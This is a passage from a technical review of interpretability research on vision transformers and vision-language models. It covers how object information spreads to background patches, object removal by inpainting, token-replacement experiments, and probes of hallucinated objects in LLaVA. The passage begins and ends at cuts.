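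CLIP's training loss was an obvious possible cause of the inversion, because it makes every caption in a batch compete for each image. SigLIP's loss judges each pair of image and caption separately. The method requires a class token, which the published SigLIP encoders lack, so Schaffer and colleagues trained their own version. Its 22.5 percent is higher than the 5.7 to 9.4 percent of OpenCLIP models with the same architecture and training data. This suggests that the loss contributes something, but the model is still clearly inverted.

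Inversion has little to do with accuracy. DeiT-S/16 classified 90.6 percent of the images correctly, although its aligned share was 1.4 percent. Inversion also varies within a model family. DINOv2 is aligned in its small, base and giant sizes but unexplainable in its large size. In the large model's second-to-last layer, images of animals are inverted and images of other things are not.

The background of an inverted model does not necessarily encode the object strongly. In DeiT-S/16, the average cosine similarity between a patch and the weights of the correct class was −0.23 on the object and −0.02 in the background, so the background patches are close to neutral and the object patches point away from their class. The aligned share compares only the object and background averages, so the background of an aligned model can still encode the object. ViT-B/32, the architecture that Vilas and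 colleagues studied, has an aligned share of 97.5 percent, yet the correct class ranked first in more than half of its context patches.

### How one task allows both patterns

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a network can solve a task perfectly with either pattern. Their image is a row of N numbers. One position, chosen at random, holds the object, whose number depends on its class. All the other positions hold noise that is independent of the class. The best possible classifier is

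p(i | z) = softmax over i of (log Σ_n e^ψ(i,n) + β_i)

where e^ψ(i,n) measures how much better "object of class i" explains the number at position n than "background" does, and β_i is a constant for each class. Since the classifier does not know where the object is, it adds up the evidence from all positions.

A small transformer can compute this sum in many ways. In a stripped-down version, the token at position n starts with the value e^ψ(n)/α, for some number α. Attention multiplies all these values by α and adds the total to every token. The class token starts at zero and so ends with Σ e^ψ, whatever α is. A patch token also keeps its starting value and ends with Σ e^ψ + e^ψ(n)/α. Suppose that the evidence is 8 at the object and 1 at each of two background positions:

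| α | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 11 |
| −1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| −100 | 10 | 9.92 | 9.99 |

The head takes the logarithm, which preserves the order. All three networks produce the same output for the image, so a training loss based on that output is the same for all three. But the first map is aligned, the second is inverted, and the third is almost flat.

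In the second network, a background patch has a value of 9 for the class, although its own evidence is only 1. If we replace the object with a third background position, so that the evidence is 1 everywhere, each patch ends with 3 − 1 = 2. The high value therefore came from the object through attention. The network can't have inferred the class from context, because the background is independent of the class. From the map alone, though, the object would seem to be in the background.

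This toy network has one layer and one number per patch, and the proof does not predict which pattern a real encoder will learn. Schaffer and colleagues also trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images of a randomly patterned square placed somewhere in random noise. Both patterns appeared, and the contrast between the square and the noise affected how likely each was. But in one setup, three training runs that differed only in random seed produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one unexplainable model.

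For CLIP-type encoders, it is normal for background patches to outscore the object's patches even when the object is visible. A map with high values on the water and low values at the quay therefore does not show that the boat is in the water or that the berth is empty. Repairing CLIP's maps, for example by altering the final layer as Zhou and colleagues do, can make them useful for locating objects, but the repaired maps no longer show the tokens as the encoder normally produces them.

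The inversion also does not directly apply to LLaVA, which uses CLIP's patch tokens but not its text embeddings. LLaVA's projector learns its own mapping of the tokens and may well correct for the inversion.

### Background patches that store information about the whole image

Some background tokens hold much more information about the rest of the image than their neighbours do. Darcet and colleagues found that in the largest DINOv2 model, about 2 percent of patch tokens have a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens emerge around layer 15 of 40, mainly in uniform areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, as it would in sky or open water.

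To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers chose a single token per image at random and trained a linear classifier on it. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Token | ImageNet | Aircraft types |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| High-norm patch token | 69.0 | 79.1 |
| Other patch token | 65.8 | 17.1 |

High-norm tokens are far more useful than other tokens for identifying aircraft types, but they carry much less information about their own place in the image. A linear classifier recovered their position with 22.8 percent accuracy, against 41.7 percent for other tokens. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network detects patches with little information of their own and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

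If a water token is one of these high-norm tokens, its "boat" reading may be a copy of the encoder's summary of the scene. That summary may reflect a visible boat or only the harbour, and the high norm can't be used to tell which.

High-norm tokens are also too rare to explain the results in ViT-B/32. At 2 percent, only about a dozen of LLaVA's 576 patch tokens would be high-norm. Ordinary tokens carry global information too, as the 65.8 percent on ImageNet shows. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports the same for CLIP's ViT-L/14, where linear probes in the middle layers get more information about the image's class from ordinary patch tokens than from the class token. The class token overtakes them only in the final layers.

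Darcet and colleagues eliminate the high-norm patches by adding a few register tokens, which correspond to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store global information. In a smaller experiment with aircraft, a register reached 71.1 percent accuracy, close to the 73.3 percent of the high-norm patches it replaced, and the ordinary patches barely changed. Registers therefore remove the extreme cases but leave the weaker, more widespread traces. They also do not determine whether a model is aligned. In Schaffer and colleagues' tests, they raised the aligned share of the giant DINOv2 from 75.6 to 96.8 percent but lowered that of the large one from 63.5 to 41.1 percent.

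Shi and colleagues argue that high norms are only a late symptom. They score each patch by its cosine similarity to the class token and check whether the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's bounding box. It was inside the box in 42.7 percent of images for a vision transformer trained on labels, compared with 68.4 percent for ResNet, a convolutional network. Adding registers to the transformer did not help (41.5 percent). The percentage hardly changed during training, so the pattern appeared early.

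They then masked patches of the input image in order of this score. Masking the highest-scoring 50 to 70 percent, which are mostly background, did not reduce the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and sometimes improved it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches, where most of the object lies, reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. The model can evidently classify images without the pixels of the high-scoring patches, although the tokens for those patches resemble its summary of the image. The simplest explanation is that these tokens received their content from the object, as Shi and colleagues propose.

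This is good evidence for broadcast, but it does not rule out context inference, because the masking that preserved accuracy left the object intact. The drop in accuracy in the other condition shows that the surroundings are a poor substitute for the object in the final answer. This result is compatible with a rate of 38.68 percent in single patches, especially since the models and measures differ.

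The bounding-box result is compatible with the aligned share of 98.4 percent for ViT-B/16 because the two scores measure different things. Similarity to the class token depends on everything the two vectors have in common, while the classification head's score depends only on what counts towards one class. Training recipes also matter, as DeiT-S/16 shows.

When Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the box in 59.8 percent of images, up from 50.1 percent. This supports the idea that long-range exchange plays a role. The model's accuracy also dropped from 72.3 to 63.9 percent, so sharing information across the image seems to help these networks classify images.

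### Reading one object from the patches of another

Most of these experiments use photographs with a single main object, whereas a harbour contains many. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, selected 16,288 COCO images showing one of two primary objects and one of several secondary ones, such as a cat or dog with a bench, chair, couch or bed. They balanced the combinations so that the furniture doesn't help predict the animal, and trained linear probes on tokens from different places.

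In a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, a single token from anywhere in the image identified the primary object with an accuracy of 0.84. A token from the object itself reached 0.88, hardly more. In a convolutional version of CLIP, where information spreads less freely between positions, a random location reached only 0.72. The researchers also measured entanglement as the ratio

M₂ = A_sp / A_pp

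where A_sp is the accuracy of reading the primary object from the secondary object's patches, and A_pp is the accuracy of reading it from its own. For the ImageNet transformer, the reported accuracies of 0.88 and 0.93 give a ratio of about 0.95. The couch reveals the species of the animal almost as well as the animal does.

Khajuria and colleagues also compared tokens with each other in BLIP, a vision-language model trained to caption images. In a photograph of a dog and a pillow, many tokens outside the pillow closely resembled a token on it in the last layer. This is one example image without a count, so it doesn't show how common the effect is. The resemblance could mean that information about the pillow spread across the image, or that the pillow's token became less distinctive and more like a general description of the scene. The second reading is plausible because BLIP's accuracy on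 secondary objects falls in its last few layers.

Information also spreads between the parts of a single object. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) finds strong leakage in modern pre-trained vision transformers, where the vector for one part of an object also describes other parts. Selecting tokens after the encoder has mixed the parts cannot separate them. Masking the input image reduces the leakage considerably but takes roughly twice the compute.

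Because the images are balanced, broadcast is the likely explanation for much of the entanglement, at least for cats and dogs, which live in the same rooms. But in one of the six groups of images, the probe has to distinguish trains from buses in scenes with benches, backpacks, handbags or traffic lights. Balancing those objects doesn't balance the rails and roads, which would let the probe identify the vehicle even if it were absent from the image.

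## Removing the object and reading the encoder again

To separate broadcast information from context inference, researchers can erase the boat from a copy of the photograph and fill the gap with plausible background, a step called inpainting. If the encoder still gives the open water a high score for "boat" in this object-removed image, and no trace of the boat remains, then a visible boat cannot be the cause.

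### Making the object-removed image

The test has six steps:

1. Take the object's mask, which marks the pixels that show it.
2. Enlarge the mask slightly.
3. Inpaint the masked region.
4. Check that the object is gone.
5. Run the encoder on the edited image, starting from the first layer.
6. Score each patch token for the object and compare it with the score of the same patch in the original.

The mask comes from a dataset such as COCO, whose annotators outlined the objects, or from a segmentation model. Both kinds of mask are usually too tight and leave a silhouette of the object. In *Adversarial Scene Editing*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2018) removed objects from COCO images and ran a separate classifier on the results. The classifier no longer detected the object in 66 percent of cases with the annotators' masks, 68 percent with masks from the segmentation model Mask R-CNN, and 75 percent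 with enlarged masks. The difference was much larger with human judges. For images of people, a removal counted as successful only if all three judges saw no person, and the success rate rose from 30 percent with tight masks to 73 percent with enlarged ones.

There is no standard for how much to enlarge the mask. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) enlarged each mask by 20 percent before erasing the object with LaMa, a widely used inpainting network. For a patch-by-patch comparison, it makes sense to enlarge the mask until it covers every patch that contains any part of the object. A much wider mask would also erase the mooring posts, which have to stay in the image for the test.

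Large objects are a problem because the inpainter has to generate most of the scene. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) therefore discarded masks that covered more than 30 percent of the image.

In Shetty and colleagues' method, the edited image y combines the original pixels with the generated ones:

y = (1 − m) · x + m · G((1 − m) · x)

Here x is the original image, m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and G is the inpainting network, which receives only the unmasked pixels. Pixels outside the mask stay the same, so if the token for a distant patch of water changes, the change must have reached it through attention. Editors that redraw the whole picture can also change pixels outside the mask. When Shetty and colleagues tried such a network, it shifted the colours of an entire image while removing one person. Pasting only the masked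 region of the edited picture into the original avoids this problem.

People should do the check in step 4, rather than a classifier or a vision-language model. A positive answer from a model may mean that part of the boat is still there or that the model inferred a boat from the harbour. Discarding every positive case would therefore remove the evidence for context inference, which is the effect under test. Wen and colleagues recruited 14 annotators to confirm that the objects were gone, then reviewed the flagged images and excluded those with incomplete removals.

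### Three places to cut

Researchers can also remove the object's tokens instead of its pixels, and the result then depends on when they do it.

| Cut | Broadcast information | What a remaining reading may rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the pixels and rerun the encoder | removed | context inference, leftover traces, artefacts of the inpainting |
| Delete the object's tokens before the first layer | removed | context inference, leftover traces, the shape of the gap |
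| Replace the object's tokens after the encoder | still present in other tokens | broadcast information, context inference, leftover traces |

The first two methods remove the object before any attention step, so the encoder can spread only leftover traces of it to other tokens. Deleting tokens, as Vilas and colleagues did in ViT-B/32, needs no inpainter, but it gives the encoder an incomplete grid, which may never have occurred in its training. Editing the pixels gives it a complete and fairly normal image.

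The third cut comes after attention has run in every layer of the encoder, so the token for the water may already contain information about the boat. Replacing the tokens for the hull does not remove that information, so this cut cannot show that a reading elsewhere in the image comes from context. It is still useful for measuring how much a language model depends on the tokens at the object's position.

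### Traces and artefacts

How the gap is filled affects how much of the object remains. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used four methods to cover the bird in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A classifier identified 92.3 percent of the original images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 26.4 percent with blurring, 13.3 percent with grey fill, 8.9 percent with inpainting and 4.4 percent with random noise.

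Blurring, grey and noise all leave the bird's outline visible, and only inpainting removes it. The lower figure for noise doesn't make it a better way to remove an object, because the classifier was unlikely to have been trained on such images and noise may also disrupt its use of the surroundings. The remaining 8.9 percent is far above the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. It could come from the birds' habitats or from poor removals, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

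Blur is also a problem in the reverse test, where researchers keep the object and remove its surroundings. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) found that encoders still pick up the coarse layout of a scene from a heavily blurred background. Softening the hard edge around the object changed the results by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

An inpainter may also paint the object back, because it learns which content fits which surroundings, and a gap beside a quay with mooring posts is a plausible place for a boat. If a new boat appears in the edited image, the encoder will detect it correctly, and the result will look like context inference. *CLIPAway* (2024) reports that diffusion models, the most common type of image generator, often replace the object or insert something new. Older networks trained to fool a detector of generated images rarely do this, but they leave unrealistic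 backgrounds. Removal can also fail. In the comparisons in *Inst-Inpaint* (2023), one image editor left certain objects wholly or partly in place.

Part of the cause is how inpainters are trained. They usually learn by restoring a hidden region of a photograph, and if that region coincides with an object, they learn to redraw objects. Shetty and colleagues avoided this by training with masks taken from other images, which rarely line up with an object in the image being restored.

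The surroundings can reveal what was removed even when the inpainting is good. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) describes a model designed to use the rest of an image to predict which objects would fit a region, and suggests using it to work out what an edited region originally showed.

The mask should also cover the boat's shadow, reflection and wake, since these are traces of the boat too. Wen and colleagues similarly removed a television together with its pink LED light in one scene.

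### A worked example with two controls

Two more images help interpret the result. The first keeps the boat but has a region of the same size inpainted elsewhere, which shows how much the editing itself changes the scores. This region should be about as far from the tested patch as the boat is and should not contain other cues for boats. The second shows a scene where nobody would expect a boat, which gives a baseline for the probe.

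The following numbers are invented logits (scores before the sigmoid) from a linear probe for boats, taken at the same patch position in three harbour images and a street scene. In the harbour images, the patch shows open water.

| Image | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original, boat at the quay | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Boat removed | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Boat kept, other region inpainted | 2.8 | 0.94 |
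| Unrelated street scene | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Inpainting the other region lowers the logit by 0.2, so editing alone has little effect. Removing the boat lowers it by 1.8. The difference between the two edited harbour images, 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, is evidence of broadcast information. Both images contain an inpainted region and the water patch is identical in both, so the boat must have raised the logit through attention.

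The harbour without the boat still scores 3.2 higher than the street scene. This supports context inference, but a leftover reflection or a badly erased mast could also contribute. The best check would be a real photograph of the same berth when empty. If that photograph also scores about 1.2, traces of the boat are an unlikely explanation. If it scores −1.5, most of the 3.2 difference probably comes from the editing. Without such a photograph, the researcher can widen the mask or use a second inpainter and check whether the score stays about the same.

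The probabilities make the effect of removal look smaller than it is, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all three harbours as containing a boat, so a test that only counts positive answers would show no difference between them.

As with the deleted tokens in ViT-B/32, the 1.2 measures only what the surroundings can produce alone, so the 1.6 and 3.2 are not the shares of broadcast information and context in the original reading. All these differences will also vary in size from image to image, so one photograph is weak evidence.

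The studies described in this section rarely include the first control. In a related control in COOCo, Merlo and colleagues replaced an object with a newly generated object of the same category. The vision-language models matched the correct name slightly better on these images than on the originals. They suggest that the new objects may be more typical of their category, or that inpainting artefacts make them stand out. If the artefacts are responsible, editing can change a model's output even when the category stays the same.

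### When the absent object scores higher

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), from the same group as *Adversarial Scene Editing*, removed one object at a time from COCO images and compared the edited images with each other. If a desk has a keyboard and a monitor, a keyboard classifier should give a higher score to the image without the monitor than to the image without the keyboard. In one case it did the opposite, scoring 1.99 for the image that still showed the keyboard and 4.67 for the one that did not.

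In about 34 percent of cases across all categories, the image with the target object removed scored higher than at least one image that kept the target but had another object removed. For computer mice the figure was above 90 percent, even though the classifier's average precision for mice was 0.88. Both images in each comparison contain an inpainted region, so inpainting itself is unlikely to explain the result, though the regions differ in size.

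This is strong evidence that the surroundings can outweigh the object. The evidence comes from the output of a complete classifier built on a convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether the association was in the encoder's features or in the layers trained on top of them.

Shetty and colleagues then trained the classifier on object-removed images, penalizing it whenever the wrong image scored higher. The rate fell from 34 to 25 percent, and for mice from 95 to 36 percent. Mean average precision also rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52, on unedited photographs of objects in unusual combinations, so the classifier seems to have learned something more general than treating traces of inpainting as a sign that an object is missing.

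COOCo provides similar evidence for vision-language models. Merlo and colleagues marked a region and asked the models to name the object in it. When they covered the region with moderate noise, accuracy fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 on the original objects and almost to zero on replacement objects from other categories. The noise evidently hid most of the region's contents, so the models probably got many of their correct answers for the original objects from the scene. However, the question assumed there was an object to name, which encourages guessing.

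### Filtering out objects that models infer from context

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig) studies how these models find visible objects, and uses object removal to exclude cases where they could infer the object from context. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL3.5 with 8 billion. They started with 6,403 object annotations from COCO, each for the only object of its category in the image. They erased each object with LaMa and kept a case only if all three models identified the object in the original image and none did after removal. This left 2,248 annotations, or 35 percent.

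Hallucination is only one reason the other 4,155 cases dropped out. A case also drops out if any of the three models misses the object in the original, or if the inpainter leaves part of the object or paints a new one. Requiring all three models to pass makes the filter strict. If each passed 70 percent of cases independently, only 34 percent would remain.

An appendix gives a more direct measure. When asked whether a given object was in the image, the three models answered yes for 56 to 70 percent of removed objects. When asked to list the objects in the same images, choosing from COCO's categories, they named the removed object in only 27 to 45 percent of cases. The form of the question therefore has a large effect on false reports. Both rates may include images where the removal failed.

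The paper does not state which question the filter used, and neither fits the reported results well. If it used the list question, the models should score 100 percent on the retained originals, but they score between 58 and 83 percent. If it used the yes/no question, and the appendix measured all 6,403 cases, at most about 30 percent of cases could have passed, because one model wrongly answered yes for 70 percent of removed objects. The filter probably removed many cases of context inference, but it is unclear how well it works for the list question, which the main experiments use.

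Neo, Ong and colleagues used an earlier version of this filter in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They chose COCO images with fewer than four annotated objects and a small target object, which they covered with noise instead of inpainting. They kept the 4,318 images in which the model identified the object in the original but not under the noise. Agarwal and Nguyen's results suggest that noise might disrupt the use of context. If it does, the model would still falsely report the object in some of these images after clean inpainting.

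### Replacing the object's tokens after the encoder

Both studies then used the third kind of cut on their filtered images. After the encoder processed the original image, they replaced the image tokens at the object's position with an average image token and passed the result to the language model. The average came from ImageNet images and contains nothing specific to the picture, but it is roughly the size of the image tokens the language model normally receives.

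For Schaumlöffel and colleagues' list question, the percentages of objects named correctly were:

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10 | 65.30 | 83.30 |
| Object, mask one token narrower | 55.29 | 65.48 | 81.85 |
| Object | 19.44 | 31.41 | 33.19 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 11.25 | 15.12 | 23.71 |
| Object and two rings | 10.59 | 12.54 | 20.73 |
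| Random tokens (8 percent) | 56.58 | 63.89 | 83.10 |

In LLaVA, the object occupies 8 percent of the tokens on average. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowers performance by less than two points, while replacing the object's tokens lowers it by 39 points in the smaller model and 34 in the larger. Most of the information these models use to name an object is therefore at or near its position, although CLIP's inverted patch maps might have suggested otherwise.

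Neo and colleagues found the same concentration, but neighbouring tokens played a larger role. Their objects were small, covering an average of 12.6 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. When they replaced only these tokens, LLaVA-1.5 lost just 15 percent of its correct answers to yes/no questions. Also replacing one ring of neighbouring tokens, for 33.4 tokens in total, raised the loss to 51 percent, and a second ring raised it to 64 percent. In LLaVA-Phi, a related model, the losses were 28, 86 and 95 percent.

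Neo and colleagues conclude that object information is highly localised. This is true if the object's neighbouring tokens are included, but in most cases the models could still answer without the object's own tokens. The figures for LLaVA-1.5 are less precise than a sample of 4,318 images would give. Nearly all of its percentages for the yes/no questions and image descriptions are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 images. The percentages for LLaVA-Phi's yes/no answers appear to come from about 500.

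Intervening even later, inside the language model, leaves more paths for information about the object to reach the answer. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 100 open questions such as "What is on the bed?" When they replaced the object's tokens and one ring of neighbours, the model lost 87 percent of its correct answers. When they left the tokens in place and prevented only the position that produces the answer from attending to them, in every layer of the language model, performance fell by 33 percent. The information must have reached the answer through other positions, such as the words of the question.

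### What the remaining correct answers rest on

After Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens, the models still named between 19 and 33 percent of the objects, possibly from edges that the mask missed. Replacing only the inner tokens had almost no effect, so a small visible part may be enough to name an object. However, this narrower mask also spares many small objects entirely, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. An inaccurate mask could therefore explain much of the 8 to 16 point drop from replacing the first ring of neighbouring tokens.

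Mask error is a weaker explanation for the objects that the models still name after two rings are removed, 11 to 21 percent of the total, because the cut then extends at least two patches beyond the mask. Broadcast information could explain this result, since the encoder had already spread information about the object before the cut. The high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues described are obvious candidates for carrying it. Replacing them alone did no harm in any of the three models, but the object's own tokens were still intact in that test. Testing whether the high-norm tokens support the answer without the object's tokens would require replacing both.

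The third possibility is that the models guess from context. The filter should have removed most such cases, but the low baselines leave some doubt. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also asked the models for a bounding box around each object. Replacing the object's tokens reduced success on this task to about a sixth of its original level, while the models still gave a third to a half of their correct names. A model that names an object without locating it could be guessing from the scene, or it could be using broadcast information that includes the object's category but not its position.

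On PASCAL VOC photographs, the models still named 31 to 55 percent of the objects after the same cut. The dataset has only 20 categories, so guessing correctly would be easier if the question listed only those. Its objects may also differ from COCO's in size and setting, which makes the comparison uncertain.

Combining token replacement with object removal would help to show whether correct answers come from broadcast information, which the encoder has spread from the object to other tokens, or from guessing. Researchers could replace the same tokens, along with two rings of neighbours, in both the original and the object-removed image, and ask the same list question about each. The object-removed image contains no broadcast information, so any correct names would have to come from context or leftover traces. If the rate of correct names were 2 percent for that image and 11 percent for the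 original, most of the correct names in the original would come from broadcast information. Similar rates would point to guessing.

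## Absent objects in the image tokens of vision-language models

When LLaVA mentions a boat in describing a harbour with no boats, researchers can check whether any of its 576 image tokens decode as "boat". A positive result may come from inference from the scene, from a lookalike such as a buoy, or from noise, since the highest of several hundred scores can be fairly high by chance. Most research on these tokens aims to detect or prevent false mentions of objects and rarely separates these three explanations, but some of the results help to do so.

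### A bench in a skateboarding picture

In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA to describe a photograph of a person on a skateboard. The photograph has no bench, but LLaVA's description included two, one near the left edge and one towards the right. A linear probe gave "bench" a high probability on some image tokens. Tan and colleagues suggest that the error may begin when the model perceives the image.

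To train the probe, they had LLaVA describe photographs from COCO and used a set of rules to find the object categories that each description mentioned. These categories were the labels for every token in the conversation, whether it came from the image, the question or the answer. For each token, the probe's input was the vector that enters the language model, joined with the vectors after each of its layers.

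The labels therefore record LLaVA's answers, not the contents of the photographs. Suppose LLaVA's answers include a bench for 40 of 100 skatepark photographs, but only 10 of the 100 contain one. The probe's ideal output for a token that encodes only "skatepark" is then 0.40, which predicts LLaVA's answer well but is four times the actual frequency of benches. Like any probe trained on image-level labels, this one can also learn the link between skateparks and benches by itself.

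The probe's inputs make it hard to draw conclusions about the encoder. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 language-model layers, so only one of the 33 vectors in the probe's input would come directly from the encoder and projector. In the other 32, the image tokens have already exchanged information inside the language model, which might have combined information about a ramp and a railing into something like a representation of a bench.

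Tan and colleagues nevertheless equate the reading with the encoder's output. They point out that the image tokens come before the question and the answer, and that each token can attend only to earlier ones. The word "bench" therefore can't have leaked back from the answer, but the language model's layers could still have contributed to the reading. A probe trained only on the first of the 33 vectors would avoid this problem.

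The order of the tokens also poses a problem for the paper's main idea, that LLaVA represents absent objects because of text it has already written, such as "fork" after "knife". Text cannot affect the image tokens that come before it, so the representation of a bench in those tokens must have another cause.

The paper shows the probe's readings for only this one conversation. It doesn't report how often the probe reads "bench" when LLaVA's output mentions no bench, or whether the skateboarding picture was in the training data. Even a linear probe could memorise many training examples, because its input for a single token of the 7-billion-parameter model would contain more than 130,000 numbers. The high readings appear on only some tokens, which may point to a lookalike such as the edge of a ramp, but scene context or noise could also explain them.

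An informal experiment posted online in July 2026 tested whether words could be read from LLaVA's frozen CLIP encoder, before the language model processes the image. It used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a vector would change the words the model produces. The lens averages these estimates over many inputs and uses the result to turn vectors into word scores. From about layer 10 of the encoder's 24, it could pick out the right object from 45 candidate words. This worked only after averaging the vectors of all patches and correcting for words that score high on every image, so the method can't show whether a single patch of water decodes to "boat". The encoder test also did not look for absent objects.

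The same experiment suggests that the question may also cause false readings. With the question placed before the image, a lamp that was not in the picture had a median rank of 111 among the model's 32,000 words when the question named it. Absent objects that the question did not name had a median rank of 430, and visible objects 16. Some of the difference between named and unnamed absent objects probably comes from the question, because image tokens can attend to words that precede them.

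### Removing the tokens behind a false word

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, started from the false word instead of a probe. When a language model generates a word, its attention weights indicate which image tokens it draws on. To find the most informative layer, the researchers used 500 COCO images to measure how much of LLaVA's attention to the image fell inside the bounding box of the object it was naming. The share was above 55 percent from layer 10 to layer 25 and highest in layer 15, which they used for LLaVA-1.5.

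LLaVA's description of a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis included apples and oranges, which were not in the picture. Che and colleagues took the 14 image tokens that received the most attention for the false words and replaced them with zeros. The new description left out the apples and oranges and correctly mentioned the kiwis. Zeroing just three of the tokens, all from the lower part of a papaya, had the same effect. The logit lens decoded the three as "apple" and "orange".

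These tokens read as absent objects, and the most obvious explanation is that papaya skin can resemble an apple or an orange in colour and texture, especially in a patch only 14 pixels wide. The fruit stand may have contributed, because a smooth orange surface is more likely to be an orange there than on a road. The experiment can't measure that contribution, since the papaya was always on the stand.

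Similarly, the false word "television" drew attention to a microwave with a glass panel and a white frame, and "laptop" to a black notebook on a desk. "Baseball glove" fits less well, because it drew attention to a baseball, which looks little like a glove but often appears with one. Che and colleagues include it among the visual resemblances, although co-occurrence seems a better explanation. They do not report how the logit lens decodes the tokens for the ball, so it is unclear whether those tokens decode to "glove" or whether the language model linked "ball" to "glove".

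To test the effect on more images, the researchers collected 200 COCO photographs for which LLaVA's descriptions consistently include absent objects. Human annotators identified 284 hallucinated and 333 real objects in the descriptions. Zeroing the five most attended tokens for each false word removed 74 percent of the hallucinated objects and left 68 percent of the descriptions with none. Zeroing eight tokens per word removed about 80 percent of the hallucinated objects, compared with about 10 percent of the real ones.

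Much of this difference could come from object size. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' COCO images, an object covered about 46 of LLaVA's tokens on average. Removing eight tokens leaves most of such an object in place, while a lookalike may cover only a few. The real objects that disappeared tended to be small or at the edge of the image, which supports this explanation.

Che and colleagues also tried other replacements for the same five tokens:

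| Replacement | Hallucinated objects removed | Images left without any |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.17% | 68.27% |
| Average of all image tokens | 66.67% | 55.17% |
| Randomly chosen image token | 63.33% | 58.56% |
| Neighbouring token | 61.25% | 55.17% |

The last three rows help assess context inference. The average token still carries information about the scene, and a neighbouring token usually shows similar surroundings. If any token from a harbour could make LLaVA mention a boat, most false words should have remained after these replacements. More than 60 percent disappeared, which suggests that the content of the original tokens mattered.

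However, hallucinated objects may disappear after almost any change to the input. The descriptions are long, and one different word near the start can alter everything that follows. For one photograph of cats and cups, zeroing a single token removed a false baseball glove and a false cell phone from the description. All four replacements in the table apply to the most attended tokens, so the table doesn't show how many false words would disappear if the researchers replaced five tokens elsewhere in the image.

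Che and colleagues also compared applying the zeros at different stages. Without intervention, 49.6 percent of LLaVA's descriptions named at least one object missing from COCO's annotations. Zeroing the selected image tokens lowered this to 38.8 percent, zeroing the same positions in the encoder's output to 40.4 percent, and blanking the corresponding patches of the picture to 39.0 percent. They conclude that the misleading information comes from the image itself and has little to do with the encoder or projector.

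That conclusion goes too far, because blanking the papaya would prevent the error whether the encoder or the language model mistakes it for an apple. The similar percentages do favour local causes, such as lookalikes, over scene context. If a token had read as "boat" only because the encoder gave it information about the whole harbour, blanking its own patch should have had a weaker effect, since attention could still bring in the same information from the other patches. However, a blank patch may also disturb the encoder in other ways.

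The paper's estimate that "visual bias" accounts for 80 percent of hallucinated objects also needs careful interpretation. When the researchers added strong noise to the whole image, only 20 percent of the hallucinated objects remained in the descriptions. EAZY could not remove 43 percent of these, so they attribute 0.20 × 0.43 = 8.6 percent of the total to the language model's expectations and the remaining 11.4 percent to other causes. But the noise hides the whole scene, so the 80 percent includes false objects that LLaVA inferred from visible surroundings. Some objects may also have disappeared only because the model writes shorter descriptions of noisy images.

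### The strength of a false reading

Before EAZY, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, had already used the logit lens to compare real and absent objects. They defined the model's internal confidence in an object as its highest probability on any image token in any layer:

c(boat) = max over tokens i and layers l of softmax(W · h_i,l) at "boat"

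Here h_i,l is the state of image token i after layer l, and W is the output matrix that the logit lens uses. On 5,000 COCO images, this value tended to be higher for objects in the image than for absent ones, in both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another vision-language model. It also distinguished real from hallucinated objects among those the models mentioned. Its average precision was higher than that of the model's output probability, by a relative 22 percent for LLaVA and 47 percent for InstructBLIP.

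Internal confidence did less well in later tests. On the 200 images that Che and colleagues collected, it correctly classified 62.6 percent of the objects LLaVA mentioned as real or hallucinated, compared with 54 percent for calling every object real. Their own test, which zeroes an object's most attended tokens and checks whether its name disappears, reached 78.8 percent. These images are probably harder than average, because Che and colleagues chose images on which LLaVA consistently made the same mistake.

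Low internal confidence would be consistent with the model inferring an object from context, because surroundings alone usually give a weaker reading than surroundings and object together. But something in the image that vaguely resembles the object would also produce a weak reading, and so would noise, especially because c is the maximum of 576 × 32 = 18,432 values in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

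A better test of context inference would compare absent objects with each other. In a kitchen with neither a microwave nor a surfboard, context inference predicts a higher value for "microwave" than for "surfboard". Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues group all absent objects together, so their comparison can't show whether this difference exists.

They also tried to erase objects by editing the image tokens. Let t be the vector that the language model produces for the word "boat". At one layer, every image token h with a positive dot product with t changes to

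h′ = h − α · (h · t / ‖t‖²) · t

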